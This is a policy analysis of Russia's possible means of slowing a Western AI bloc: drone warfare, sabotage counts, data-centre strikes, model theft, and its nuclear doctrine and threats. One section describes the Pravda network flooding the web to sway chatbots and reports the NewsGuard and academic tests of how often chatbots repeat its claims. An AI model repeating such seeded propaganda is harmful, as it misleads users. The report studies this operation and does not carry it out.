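*How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026), an opinion article in The Moscow Times, argues that Russia is becoming a leader in applying machine learning to war despite lagging in frontier models. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) in Washington judged in June 2025 that the battlefield AI revolution had not yet arrived. Dubow's case is stronger for a much simpler weapon than the V2U drone.

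The Molniya is a foam-and-plywood drone that volunteers first built in garages. Its operator picks a target on the screen, and a small computer then follows that patch of contrast until impact, even if jamming cuts the link. The software cannot tell a tank from a tractor. The first version cost about $300 and the best-equipped one about $5,000, compared with around $50,000 for the Lancet, an established Russian attack drone. In September 2025 Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. Even at $5,000 each, the Molniyas would have cost about $11 million, compared with about $20 million for the Lancets.

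Russia gets results when soldiers test something cheap and the state then pays for mass production. Private drone schools spread the new methods faster than the army's own courses do. This approach fits Putin's view that using AI matters more than leading in it. The Kronshtadt company, by contrast, began promising AI-controlled swarms in 2021, but nobody has seen one in combat, and by August 2025 industry observers expected it to go bankrupt.

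Modest AI can offset weakness in frontier AI in a war of this kind, where the useful models are tiny and the hard part is making thousands of drones and training their crews. The advantage is fragile because Ukraine fields similar weapons and Western engineers can copy anything that works, using better models to write the software and generate training data. Frontier AI could also matter most where Russia's drones are no help, such as in hacking, analysing intelligence or designing new weapons.

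These activities could make a Western lead less useful, though they would not delay it. Amodei's plan relies on turning better AI into military superiority, and cheap autonomous drones make that superiority harder to use near Russia's borders. The activities also add little risk of retaliation, since Russia is already at war and under sanctions.

### Counting sabotage

Russia's campaign in Europe includes attacks on the bloc's own territory. Several institutes count these attacks, but their totals differ because they use different criteria. CSIS's *Russia’s Shadow War Against the West* covers attacks on transport, government, infrastructure and industry, including cable damage by ships' anchors. *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, explains that ICCT and the Slovak think tank GLOBSEC include an incident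 only when evidence allows them to attribute it to Russia with confidence. The London-based International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) uses broader criteria, and The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) summarises its latest paper. The Associated Press keeps a database, described in Taipei Times (2025), of incidents that Western officials link to Russia.

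| Who counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 2023 to 2024 | nearly tripled |
| CSIS | first half of 2025 | 4 incidents |
| IISS | 2023 to 2024 | almost quadrupled |
| IISS | year to September 2026 | sabotage up 16% |
| Associated Press | 2022 to December 2025 | 145 incidents |
| ICCT and GLOBSEC | February 2022 to February 2026 | 151 incidents |
| German authorities | 2025, Germany only | 320 suspected attempts |

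Incident counts depend heavily on method, and Germany is the clearest example. IISS recorded 55 incidents across Europe between November 2024 and March 2025, about 28 of them (51%) in Germany. ICCT and GLOBSEC attribute only 15 German incidents to Russia over four years. The German authorities suspected 320 in one year but rarely identified a culprit.

Recent figures are also the least reliable. CSIS counted four incidents in early 2025, which Small Wars Journal (2025) cited as a steep drop and which looked like a success for European counter-intelligence. ICCT and GLOBSEC have since added eight incidents from the same months, because many cases become public only when an investigation ends. The IISS percentages also need care, because the yearly totals differ. Arson made up 16% of recorded incidents in the latest year (14 cases) and 7% the year before (seven cases), which implies totals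 of roughly 90 and 100. The wider campaign therefore shrank while the violent part of it grew.

Attribution is hard because Russia has mostly stopped using its own officers. European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover after the invasion of Ukraine. The risk firm Dragonfly estimates that officers carried out 64% of incidents before 2022 and fewer than one in ten since 2024 (Cole, 2026, *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*). Of the 172 perpetrators that ICCT and GLOBSEC have identified, about 95% had no formal link to Russian intelligence. Nearly all of them did it for money, some did not know who the client was, and around half travelled to the country for the job and left immediately afterwards. Russia denies waging a hybrid war, and prosecutors who catch a hired perpetrator still have trouble proving that Russia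 was behind the attack.

### Power lines, cables and data centres

Power supply has been a minor target so far. Energy accounted for 7% of the incidents that IISS recorded in the year to September 2026, or about six, against 28% for the arms industry and 22% for transport. German police detained two Belarusians in 2026 on suspicion of planning arson near a railway and a power line, according to *Russia’s Sabotage Campaign in Europe* (2026) by the Robert Lansing Institute, which is strongly critical of Moscow. In December 2025 hackers attacked over 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a large heating plant without causing a blackout. Poland blamed Russia, but specialists disagreed about which Russian service was responsible.

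Ships have damaged several cables in the Baltic, and proving intent has been almost impossible. On Christmas Day 2024 the tanker *Eagle S* dragged its anchor across a power cable and four telecoms cables between Finland and Estonia. A Helsinki court dismissed the case against its officers in October 2025, ruling that Finland had no jurisdiction. In a later case, Finnish officials found sanctioned Russian steel aboard a ship suspected of breaking a cable, but they have not publicly called the damage intentional, according to ACLED, a research group that maps conflicts.

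There is no well-documented Russian attack on a data centre inside the EU. The closest case is a series of fires at ground stations for Starlink, the satellite internet service. DCD's *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack* reported that arsonists attacked a station near Warsaw on 23 September 2026 and that Turkish police later arrested 85 people. Poland blames Russian intelligence, and Lithuanian police have linked fires in three EU countries to the same group. Ukraine's army depends on Starlink, so even these targets were probably chosen more because of the war than because of computing.

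There have now been enough wartime attacks on data centres to learn from. Russia fired a cruise missile at a Ukrainian government data centre early in the invasion, Microsoft reported in 2022, but Ukraine had already begun moving its records to servers abroad, and the government kept working. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones struck three Yandex sites, a Sber centre and a server farm of the social network VKontakte in five Russian regions. Payments, navigation and cloud services failed persistently, and experts told Euronews that repairs could take months or years (*Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities*, 2026). The Vladimir site was the third Yandex data centre to be hit, according to DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia*.

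A data centre is easy to damage and slow to repair, and off-site backups protect its data but not its computing power. A company can restore its customers' files in another country within days, but it cannot replace tens of thousands of linked AI chips that quickly, so the largest training sites look like attractive targets to anyone who wants to slow a rival down.

### How much delay sabotage could buy

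Russia would barely slow the growth of the world's AI compute by destroying a single data center. Even Colossus 2 probably holds under 6% of the world's AI compute at the start of 2026. With the total growing 3.3-fold a year, the world adds that much in under three weeks. The loss would hurt the owner for much longer, but its competitors would carry on. To set total compute back by a year, an attacker would have to destroy about 70% of it.

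Most of that compute is also in the United States, where no one has exposed a comparable Russian network of hired arsonists. Damage to the few factories that make advanced chips would last longer, but the most important ones are in Taiwan, and losing them would hurt China, Russia's main supplier. Fires in Europe could raise insurance and security costs and perhaps push some projects to other continents, but they would hardly slow the American laboratories that would lead any Western bloc.

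European governments have responded even to attacks that killed no one. After an attempted drone attack on a Ukrainian transport plane at Leipzig airport in August 2026, Germany moved to close the Russian consulate in Bonn and the Russian House in Berlin. Estonia blames Russian intelligence for an arson attack that month on Milrem Robotics, a Tallinn maker of unmanned vehicles (*Russia Ordered Arson Attack on Estonia’s Milrem Robotics Defense Company, Authorities Say*, UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet). In November, Estonia announced that it would close all its border crossings with Russia. Poland put 10,000 troops on guard after saboteurs blew up a railway line. IISS found that the campaign had not significantly reduced military aid to Ukraine, while European defence spending rose by around 12% in both 2024 and 2025. It also found that Europe had not made sabotage unattractive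 to the Kremlin, presumably because Moscow can tolerate losing consulates.

An attack on a major American AI site would hit one of the country's most valuable industries and might kill people, and Washington could respond in kind. Russia would do badly in such an exchange because it has few AI chips and cannot order replacements from Nvidia. Ukraine has also just shown that drones can reach the buildings of Russia's largest AI companies. MAIM, a proposal for deterrence between AI powers, is based on mutual sabotage of AI projects, which deters best when both sides have something comparable to lose.

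### Stealing instead of breaking

Stealing Western AI technology would help Russia catch up more than it would slow the West. Russian intelligence is capable of such theft. Microsoft disclosed in 2024 that hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service had broken into its corporate e-mail and then reached some of its source code. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked for the chip-machine maker ASML to three years in prison for passing chipmaking information to Russia. RAND concluded in 2024 that AI developers could not yet protect a model's parameters from theft by the most capable states.

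There is no public evidence that Russia has stolen a frontier model, and its access to open-weight models reduces its incentive to try. CSIS found that Russian developers build military and government applications on the American Llama, the French Mistral, and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek, which are free and carry no diplomatic risk. A stolen frontier model would be much better, and Russia has enough chips to run one for a few thousand analysts or hackers. But Russia would get only one version, without the people and compute needed to produce the next, and laboratories now replace their best models within months.

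The most useful thing for Russia to steal would be a model with strong hacking abilities, such as Anthropic's Mythos, because Russia could get enough use out of it to justify the theft before it went out of date. Even so, the theft would shorten the West's lead by months at most, and only in one field. It would also give Washington a strong reason to tighten security and share less with allies, which might help Moscow almost as much as having the model.

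### What chatbots repeat

Moscow could also try to influence the models that Westerners use. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites (unconnected with the old Soviet newspaper) that translate and republish Russian propaganda. Few people read them, and some have only about 1,000 visitors a month, according to DW, the German broadcaster. NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, published *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), which argued that the sites are meant for machines to read. It counted 3.6 million of the network's articles in 2024 and quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI".

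NewsGuard put each of 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network to ten chatbots in three styles. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.5% of answers, identified it as disinformation in 48.2% and gave no clear answer in 18.2%, according to The Decoder. Researchers at Manchester and Bern then ran their own test in April 2025, reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025). They put 13 questions to four chatbots, four times in each of two countries, and got 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning or as one side of "conflicting reports".

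Much of the gap comes from how the questions were asked. NewsGuard asks about each falsehood neutrally, then with a question that assumes it is true, and then as someone who wants help spreading it. A chatbot that writes a propaganda article when asked counts as repeating the claim. The academics asked each question neutrally and demanded a yes or no, so a chatbot had to take a position and had little chance to go along with a false premise or a request for propaganda. They also tested only the four most popular chatbots they could access, which may be better guarded than the average of NewsGuard's ten. They accuse NewsGuard of not publishing all its prompts or its scoring rules, and of mixing repeated claims with claims that chatbots had flagged as false. The published breakdown does separate the two, but without the scoring rules outsiders cannot check how NewsGuard classified the answers.

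NewsGuard's figure is therefore closer to what a determined propagandist can get out of a chatbot, and the academic figure is closer to what a curious user would get.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the remaining cases to "data voids", subjects that reliable sources have barely covered. Their three questions on well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced no Pravda links in 96 answers. Five questions on obscure stories that only Pravda sites carried produced 20 links in 160 answers. Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, but never cited a Pravda site, so visible links to the network don't explain its errors.

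This is good evidence against the idea that Pravda has taken over chatbots' sources, but the distinction between flooding and gaps is less sharp than the study suggests. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill some gaps by accident, and can keep publishing at almost no cost. The sample was also small, in English, and limited to one day. In October 2025, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found that chatbots also cited Russian state media on the war in Ukraine, though a chatbot can cite a source without endorsing its claims.

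The dispute hardly matters for an AI race. A chatbot that repeats a false story about biological laboratories is no less capable, and a developer can quickly block a known list of websites. Influence operations could slow Western AI only through politics, by feeding opposition to data centres, chip controls or the alliance itself. In September 2026 the board of Loudoun County in Virginia, home to the world's densest cluster of data centres, voted to pause new applications, DCD reported. That opposition did not need Russian help, but Moscow could try to amplify such campaigns at little risk. When the United States caught Russia paying for American political videos in 2024, it charged two employees of the broadcaster RT and seized 32 web domains. But exposure would give the data centres' supporters a strong argument, and because the industry can build in other counties, a few local pauses would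 delay it by only weeks or months.

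## Russia's nuclear doctrine and threats since 2022

European governments have responded to Russian sabotage by closing consulates and guarding railways, but they are far more cautious about Russia's nuclear weapons. Since February 2022, Moscow has tried to use that caution to limit Western help for Ukraine. Its nuclear threats have continued for almost five years, and their results are the best evidence of what Russia can gain from them.

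### Second strike, stability and signalling

A country has a second-strike capability if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. This depends on how many of its warheads would survive. An attacker knows where the missile silos and airfields are, but would struggle to find submarines at sea or missiles on trucks moving through forests.

When both sides could still retaliate after a nuclear attack, neither gains by striking first, however bad a crisis becomes. This is the core of strategic stability, which also means that no nuclear power gains by racing to build more weapons. Moscow and Washington agreed on roughly that meaning in 1990. Missile defence complicates it, because a shield too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. Russia's leaders have long believed that American missile defences will one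 day threaten their ability to retaliate. The national security strategy that Putin approved in 2021 attributes the growing threats to Russia to the United States dismantling arms control, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Arms Control Putin Style Goes Nowhere*.

Nuclear signalling is the use of words, exercises, deployments or tests to remind an opponent of the risk of nuclear war. Opponents tend to discount words because they take almost no effort or risk. Moving warheads from storage to their launchers would be a much stronger signal, because it is slow, visible to satellites and dangerous in itself.

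### The arsenal in 2026

*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists, estimates how many warheads Russia had as of March. Most researchers use the Federation's counts.

| Category | Warheads |
|---|---|
| Deployed on land-based long-range missiles | 892 |
| Deployed on submarines | 704 |
| At bomber bases | 200 |
| Strategic, in storage | 810 |
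| Non-strategic (shorter-range) | 1,794 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantling | 1,020 |
| Total | 5,420 |

The figure for non-strategic weapons is the least certain, because nearly all their launchers can also fire conventional warheads. In March the US military said Russia had up to 2,000 of these weapons. The large increase it had predicted five years earlier has not happened.

Russia's second-strike capability looks secure. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 13 missile submarines and about 200 truck-mounted missiles. Even if a surprise attack destroyed nine-tenths of Russia's 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, about 180 would remain, enough to hit each of the 100 largest American cities with one warhead and use another 80 against Europe.

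Russia can launch missiles from silos and submarines within minutes. It has normally kept its non-strategic warheads in central depots, away from their launchers. Putin said in December 2024 that non-strategic forces should be on constant alert, but Kristensen and colleagues have seen no sign that Russia now keeps the warheads on the missiles. They also report that either the defence minister or the chief of the general staff must sign a launch order from Putin.

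The modernisation of the arsenal is going less well. The Sarmat, a heavy missile due to enter service in 2018, had a successful test flight in April 2022, but another exploded in September 2024 and wrecked its test silo. The next known successful test was on 12 May 2026. These setbacks matter little for deterrence, since the older missiles still work, but they are a reason to be sceptical of Russian announcements about new weapons.

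### The doctrine of November 2024

Putin approved Russia's current nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024, replacing a version from 2020. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) is the official English text. Clause 5 describes nuclear weapons as a means of deterrence and their use as "an extreme and compelled measure".

Clause 15 lists ten "military risks" that nuclear deterrence is supposed to neutralise. It is easy to confuse with clause 19, which lists the conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. MEMRI's *Russian President Putin Signs Executive Order*, a translation by an American media-monitoring institute, calls the risks "military dangers", which is closer to the Russian. In Russian military documents, a danger is a situation that could, under certain conditions, grow into a threat, and a threat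 is a real possibility of armed conflict.

| Situation | Clause | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Another country stations nuclear weapons in a non-nuclear state | 15(e) | Danger |
| A military bloc forms or expands and moves its military infrastructure to Russia's borders | 15(f) | Danger |
| An adversary tries to isolate part of Russia's territory | 15(g) | Danger |
| Reliable data show ballistic missiles attacking Russia or an ally | 19(a) | May justify nuclear use |
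| An adversary uses weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies or its forces abroad | 19(b) | May justify nuclear use |
| An adversary's actions would disrupt Russia's nuclear retaliation | 19(c) | May justify nuclear use |
| Conventional aggression creates a critical threat to Russia or Belarus | 19(d) | May justify nuclear use |
| Reliable data show a massive air attack crossing the Russian border | 19(e) | May justify nuclear use |

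Under Russia's nuclear doctrine, a hostile bloc is a reason to keep the deterrent strong and watch what the bloc does, but its existence is not grounds for a nuclear strike. Clause 15(f) concerns military coalitions whose infrastructure approaches Russia's borders, so it would not apply to an alliance that only shared AI chips and models. However, Clause 10 treats aggression by one member of a military coalition as aggression by all of them.

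Under clause 11, if a non-nuclear state attacks Russia "with the participation or support of a nuclear state", Russia considers it a joint attack by both. Putin was obviously thinking of Ukraine and the United States. The idea has a precedent in Russia's 1995 promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states unless they attacked in association with a nuclear power. Clause 11 only defines who counts as the attacker, and the doctrine allows a nuclear response only if the attack also meets one of the conditions in clause 19.

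The most discussed change is in clause 19(d). In 2020 Russia reserved nuclear use for conventional aggression that put "the very existence of the state" in jeopardy. The clause now refers to a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity, which sounds much easier to meet. Neither version defines its terms. A December 2026 article on the Russian news site Pronedra pointed out that the public text contains no scale for measuring "critical", such as a number of incidents or an amount of damage.

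Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and still held hundreds of square kilometres of it when Putin signed the doctrine. By the doctrine's plain wording, this was conventional aggression against Russia's territorial integrity, supported by nuclear states. The hardline colonel Andrei Pinchuk argued that it gave Moscow grounds to consider nuclear use, but Putin said in May 2025 that there had been no need for it. The doctrine lowered the formal threshold for nuclear use, but this first test suggests that Putin did not consider the incursion a critical threat and that his own threshold is still high.

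Clause 19(c), which was already in the 2020 version, matters more for advanced technology. It applies to "actions" against critical state or military infrastructure if they would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces. The clause doesn't specify a weapon, so a cyberattack on the command system could qualify as well as a missile strike. It also doesn't require an invasion or an intent to disable the nuclear forces, so it could cover an attack on another target that shared the same network.

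Clause 16(c) of Russia's nuclear doctrine makes uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use a principle of deterrence, so much of the doctrine's vagueness is deliberate. The vagueness makes opponents stay further from the threshold for nuclear use than they would if they knew exactly where it was, but it also tempts them to test where it is in small steps.

### The signals, in order

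On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Putin ordered Russia's deterrence forces into a "special regime of combat duty". The order's exact meaning was unclear outside Russia, and American officials saw no change that required them to adjust their own forces. In September, after a Ukrainian counter-offensive broke through near Kharkiv, Putin promised to defend Russian territory with every available means, saying, "This is not a bluff." Nine days later he declared four more Ukrainian regions part of Russia.

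In 2023 Russia began to signal through formal changes to its treaty commitments and nuclear deployments. In February Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. In March he announced that Russia would station non-strategic nuclear weapons in Belarus, and in November he withdrew Russia's ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests. President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus said in December 2023 that the shipments were complete, and a year later that his country was hosting "dozens" of warheads. But Kristensen and colleagues found that the most likely storage site, near Asipovichy, was still under construction in March 2026, and they know of no conclusive public evidence that any warheads are there. Warheads in Belarus would add little military capability in any case, because missiles in Kaliningrad or western Russia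 can already reach the same targets.

Russia again paired an announcement with a demonstration when it revised its nuclear doctrine. Putin previewed the changes on 25 September 2024, when Ukraine was asking for permission to fire Western long-range missiles into Russia. *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy* (Liang and Mutalov, 2024) reports that the changes came out of a year-long review by several ministries, so he had not improvised them in response to that request. The Biden administration gave permission in November anyway. Ukraine fired American ATACMS missiles into the Bryansk region on the day Putin signed the doctrine, and two days later Russia hit Dnipro with an Oreshnik missile.

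The Oreshnik is an intermediate-range ballistic missile that can carry nuclear warheads. In this launch, the missile released dummy or nearly inert warheads, and Russia warned Washington about half an hour beforehand. Moscow evidently wanted Western capitals to see a missile that could reach them without mistaking it for a nuclear attack. Russia has since stationed Oreshniks in Belarus.

In October 2025 Russia announced tests of two nuclear-powered weapons within a few days. The Burevestnik is a cruise missile powered by a small reactor, which in principle lets it fly for days and approach from any direction. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, said it had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. It had previously failed nearly a dozen tests, and an attempt to recover one from the sea in 2019 killed seven people. The Poseidon is an enormous reactor-powered torpedo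 designed to destroy coastal cities. Both weapons would get around missile defences, so they would help Russia keep its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack if American defences improved a great deal. For now, Russia can already destroy the cities they threaten.

New START, which limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 launchers each, expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin had offered to respect the limits for another year, but the US government refused, and one official called the treaty a "bad deal". Russian officials then said that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*.

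The offer was in Russia's interest because an unlimited build-up would favour the United States at first. The United States has about 1,900 warheads in reserve, more than twice as many as Russia. An often-quoted 2023 calculation suggests that Russia could raise its deployed arsenal by up to 60%, but on the 2026 figures, loading every strategic warhead in storage would add 45%, and refitting the land-based missiles would take years. The treaty's end is more a loss of information for both sides than a Russian threat. Russia stopped sharing data in 2023, and outside estimates will become less reliable each year.

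The most specific threat came in the last week of September 2026, when Russia sent NATO a written warning about Kaliningrad, a Russian region between Poland and Lithuania with no land connection to the rest of the country. Russian embassies said they had information that NATO was preparing a blockade. The embassy in Ireland said Russia would be ready to use its whole arsenal, "including nuclear weapons", if NATO tried to isolate the region, according to ABC News' *Russia warns NATO of a possible nuclear response* (2026). NATO denied that it was targeting Kaliningrad and condemned the threat. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said diplomats were reminding "hotheads" of Russia's policy documents.

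Those documents don't quite support the embassies. Clause 15(g) lists isolating Russian territory as a danger, but a blockade alone is not among the conditions for nuclear use. Russia could argue that a blockade is aggression, since a 1974 UN definition includes blockades of ports, but it would also have to show that the attackers had used conventional weapons and created a critical threat. Putin was more careful than the embassies when he spoke at the Valdai forum, a yearly conference, on 1 October. He spoke of "a direct attack" on Kaliningrad and said that the question of using all of Russia's weapons would then "inevitably and immediately be on the agenda", according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Says World Is Living Through a Dangerous Moment* (2026). His wording is close to the doctrine and stops short of saying that Russia would use those weapons.

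Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy chairman of the Security Council, published an article in a law journal on 23 November, four days after Putin, Trump and Xi had reaffirmed in Shenzhen that a nuclear war must never be fought. He wrote that NATO and Ukraine had created situations in which Russia "considers the possibility" of a strike, and that it also weighs proportionality. This is weaker than the claim that *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (Sanders, 2026) attributes to him, that the threshold has already been met. The Russian site Lenta.ru highlighted a clearer condition from the same article, an open or secret Western delivery of nuclear weapons to Kyiv. No Western government is known to plan one, so this threat is easy to make and unlikely to be tested.

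A few days later Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and envoy, said that Putin had "agreed not to use nuclear weapons" and had reassured the Americans about his intentions. Lemon's *Russian Diplomat Warns Nuclear War 'Inching Closer' With NATO* notes that nobody has independently verified Kushner's account. The day after his interview came out, Dmitry Polyanskiy, Russia's envoy to the security organisation OSCE, accused NATO of rehearsing "a direct path to nuclear war" in its exercises. Putin may want to sound reasonable in private with Washington while his diplomats frighten Europe. Kushner may also have taken Putin's remarks as a firmer commitment than they were.

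### Where the West held back

NATO has kept its forces out of the fighting in Ukraine. In March 2022 it refused to enforce a no-fly zone because its pilots would have had to shoot down Russian aircraft. Gabuev (2024), in *How Serious a Threat Is Russia's New Nuclear Doctrine?*, judged that Russia's nuclear weapons protect it against large-scale NATO involvement, but that short of that, the West was doing more and more for Ukraine.

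It is unclear whether Russia's nuclear threats deterred the West any more than its arsenal already did. Joe Biden said in December 2021, before the invasion and the nuclear alert, that sending American troops to Ukraine was "not on the table". The arsenal was probably enough to keep them out without any speeches about red lines.

The threats more plausibly affected which weapons Ukraine received and how it could use them. ATACMS is the best-documented case. Ukraine asked for the missiles in 2022, and that July Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the US was refusing partly to avoid "the road towards a third world war". Ukraine received the first ones in October 2023 and permission to fire them into Russia in November 2024. Biden also refused to send F-16 fighters in January 2023 but relented that May, and the first reached Ukraine in the summer of 2024. In October 2025 Trump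 declined to supply Tomahawk cruise missiles after a telephone call with Putin.

These delays had other causes besides fear of escalation. The Pentagon worried about its small stock of ATACMS, pilots needed months of training for the F-16, and Trump said that the United States needed its Tomahawks. Some of the fear was also of conventional retaliation, since Russia could have fired ordinary missiles at supply depots in Poland. Still, Sullivan's remark is direct evidence that the risk of Russian escalation was a factor in the decision. A two-year delay gave the Russian army time to move its depots out of range and fortify the south. That military gain is the most that anyone can plausibly credit to the threats.

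### Where Russia's red lines gave way

In September 2022 Putin declared the Kherson region Russian and promised to defend it. Ukraine retook the regional capital, the city of Kherson, six weeks later. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, despite Russian warnings of "military-technical" consequences. Ukraine then invaded Russia's Kursk region and fired American ATACMS missiles into Russia, although Putin had said that such strikes would mean NATO countries were at war with Russia.

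Two Ukrainian attacks came closer to Russia's nuclear forces. In May 2024 drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, which watches for incoming missiles. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in lorries and hit strategic bombers at several airfields. American officials estimated that about ten aircraft were destroyed. Clause 19(c) covers actions that disrupt nuclear retaliation, but Moscow did not invoke it. One reason is that Russia could absorb the damage, because bombers are the least important part of its second strike and it has other radars as well as satellites. An attack that threatened its submarines or command system would test its restraint much more, so its response in 2025 is a poor guide to what it would do.

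These cases have persuaded many in the West that Russia is bluffing. *Russian Nuclear Threats*, a 2023 assessment from the Washington think tank CEPA, said Russian policymakers were irritated that America refused to play the nuclear game and felt that they no longer inspired fear. Hans Kristensen told The Cipher Brief that the steps were "part of a game" to convince the West that Russia was serious, or to look tough at home.

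Western governments chose which of Russia's red lines to cross, and they moved slowly, watching how Moscow responded to each step before taking the next. They did not cross the lines that looked most dangerous, such as the one against sending NATO troops into battle. The absence of nuclear use so far therefore makes the remaining lines look safer to cross than they are. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in September 2024 that there had been "a genuine risk" in the autumn of 2022 that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons, but added that the West should not be unnecessarily intimidated. Bob Woodward reported in his book *War* that American intelligence had at one point put the chance at 50% if Russian forces in Kherson faced encirclement. Those forces escaped across the river, so nobody knows whether the estimate was right.

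Putin had good reasons not to use nuclear weapons even if his threats were sincere. The United States had privately threatened severe consequences, and Xi Jinping publicly opposed nuclear threats in November 2022. A tactical warhead would also have done limited damage to an army spread thinly along a thousand kilometres of front. These reasons might have mattered less to him if Russia's army had been collapsing.

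The threats have also worked against Russia. Kristensen and colleagues link them, along with Russia's modernisation, to higher defence spending and to decisions by France, the United Kingdom and the United States to enlarge their arsenals. When the doctrine came out, the Carnegie Endowment warned that it could backfire. In October 2026 Lithuania took a preliminary decision to lift its constitutional ban on hosting nuclear weapons. According to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Warns Lithuania Lifting Nuclear Arms Ban Risks Escalation* (2026), the Kremlin objected that this could start a new round of regional escalation. Clause 15 of the doctrine lists nuclear weapons in a non-nuclear neighbour as a danger, and Russian threats helped make that more likely.

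### The Karaganov debate

Some Russians concluded that the threats had failed because they were too mild. Sergei Karaganov, a well-connected foreign policy scholar who once advised the Kremlin, made this case in a June 2023 magazine article. *A Difficult but Necessary Decision* (Karaganov, 2023) argued that Russia could not decisively defeat Ukraine while the West kept arming it, and that the West did so because it had lost its fear of nuclear war. Karaganov wrote that Russia had set its nuclear threshold far too high and should lower it and move quickly up an "escalation ladder" of about two dozen steps, of which the 2022 alert and the deployment to Belarus were the first.

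Further up the escalation ladder, Karaganov proposed that Russia warn people to leave their homes near likely targets in countries that help Ukraine. If their governments still did not back down, Russia would have to "hit a bunch of targets in a number of countries". He thought the risk of retaliation would be minimal, because no American president would sacrifice Boston for Poznan. He expected China to condemn the strike in public but privately rejoice at the blow to the United States. He also wrote that AI and the robotisation of war made unintended escalation more likely, since machines can escape their owners' control.

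His plan works only if Western leaders have enough instinct for self-preservation to give way after a nuclear strike, yet he describes them as degraded people who have lost it. He argues that the strike itself would restore this instinct, but if he is wrong, Russia would have started a nuclear war with people it considers irrational.

In a reply published in the journal Russia in Global Affairs, Ivan Timofeev of the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, described what could follow if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon against a military site in Poland. He wrote that NATO might not strike back at once, but the delay would hurt Russia, because Washington could use it to organise a full trade blockade and force neutral countries to choose sides. Poland would have every reason to enter the war. Russia would then have to accept a worse position than before or fire a dozen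 more weapons. NATO could answer with cruise missiles on Crimea or Kaliningrad, and American tactical nuclear weapons might follow. If the war escalated to strategic weapons, he wrote, whoever used them first "will die second".

Timofeev also disputed the picture of a decadent West. He argued that Poland, the likely target, is one of Europe's most conservative countries, and that Washington has professional officials and officers behind its politicians. A nuclear strike, he said, would make Russia toxic to Beijing, New Delhi and Riyadh. He preferred to live with the "bleeding wound" of a hostile West, since the confrontation drains the West as well. He did not dismiss the danger that Putin might listen to Karaganov, and remarked that the invasion of Ukraine had also seemed outlandish to most observers until February 2022.

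Most Russian specialists who joined the debate opposed Karaganov's case for a nuclear first strike. In July 2023, members of his own Council on Foreign and Defence Policy signed an appeal that called such talk "pseudo-theoretical reasoning" and warned that it could lead to catastrophic decisions, Russian Life (2023) reported. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the only prominent public figure who sided with him was Dmitry Trenin, a former head of the Carnegie Moscow Center. It argued that advocates of a first strike were really looking for a way out of Russia's difficulties in Ukraine. Asked about tactical nuclear weapons at an economic forum in June 2023, Putin said that Russia saw no need to use them and that even discussing the possibility lowered the threshold for their use.

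In November 2024, Putin lowered the threshold for nuclear use, at least on paper. Karaganov had told the newspaper Kommersant that September that the new doctrine should include the concept of "nuclear escalation" (translated in MEMRI, 2024). The doctrine broadened the conditions for nuclear use, but it neither set out steps of escalation nor committed Russia to following them. Clause 5 still treats nuclear use as a last resort.

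Karaganov still argues that Russia should first hit targets in Europe with conventional weapons and, if that fails, launch limited nuclear strikes, which he expects to make Europeans stop Ukraine's attacks on Russia. He debated the American political scientist John Mearsheimer in June 2026, and Mearsheimer's *What Nuclear Taboo?* summarises his position. Mearsheimer believes that these views are widely shared in Russia. That is one visitor's impression and is hard to reconcile with the reaction of 2023, but opinion may have shifted as Ukrainian drones reached more Russian cities. Trenin, now president of the council where Timofeev works, said at a conference in 2026 that the disappearance of nuclear fear creates much broader opportunities for actually using nuclear weapons, according to the PIR Center's *Key takeaways of the speakers at the round table*. Putin still makes the final decision,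 and in October 2026 he both warned the West about Kaliningrad and called for avoiding the use of nuclear weapons.

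## Would a nuclear threat stop a Western AI bloc?

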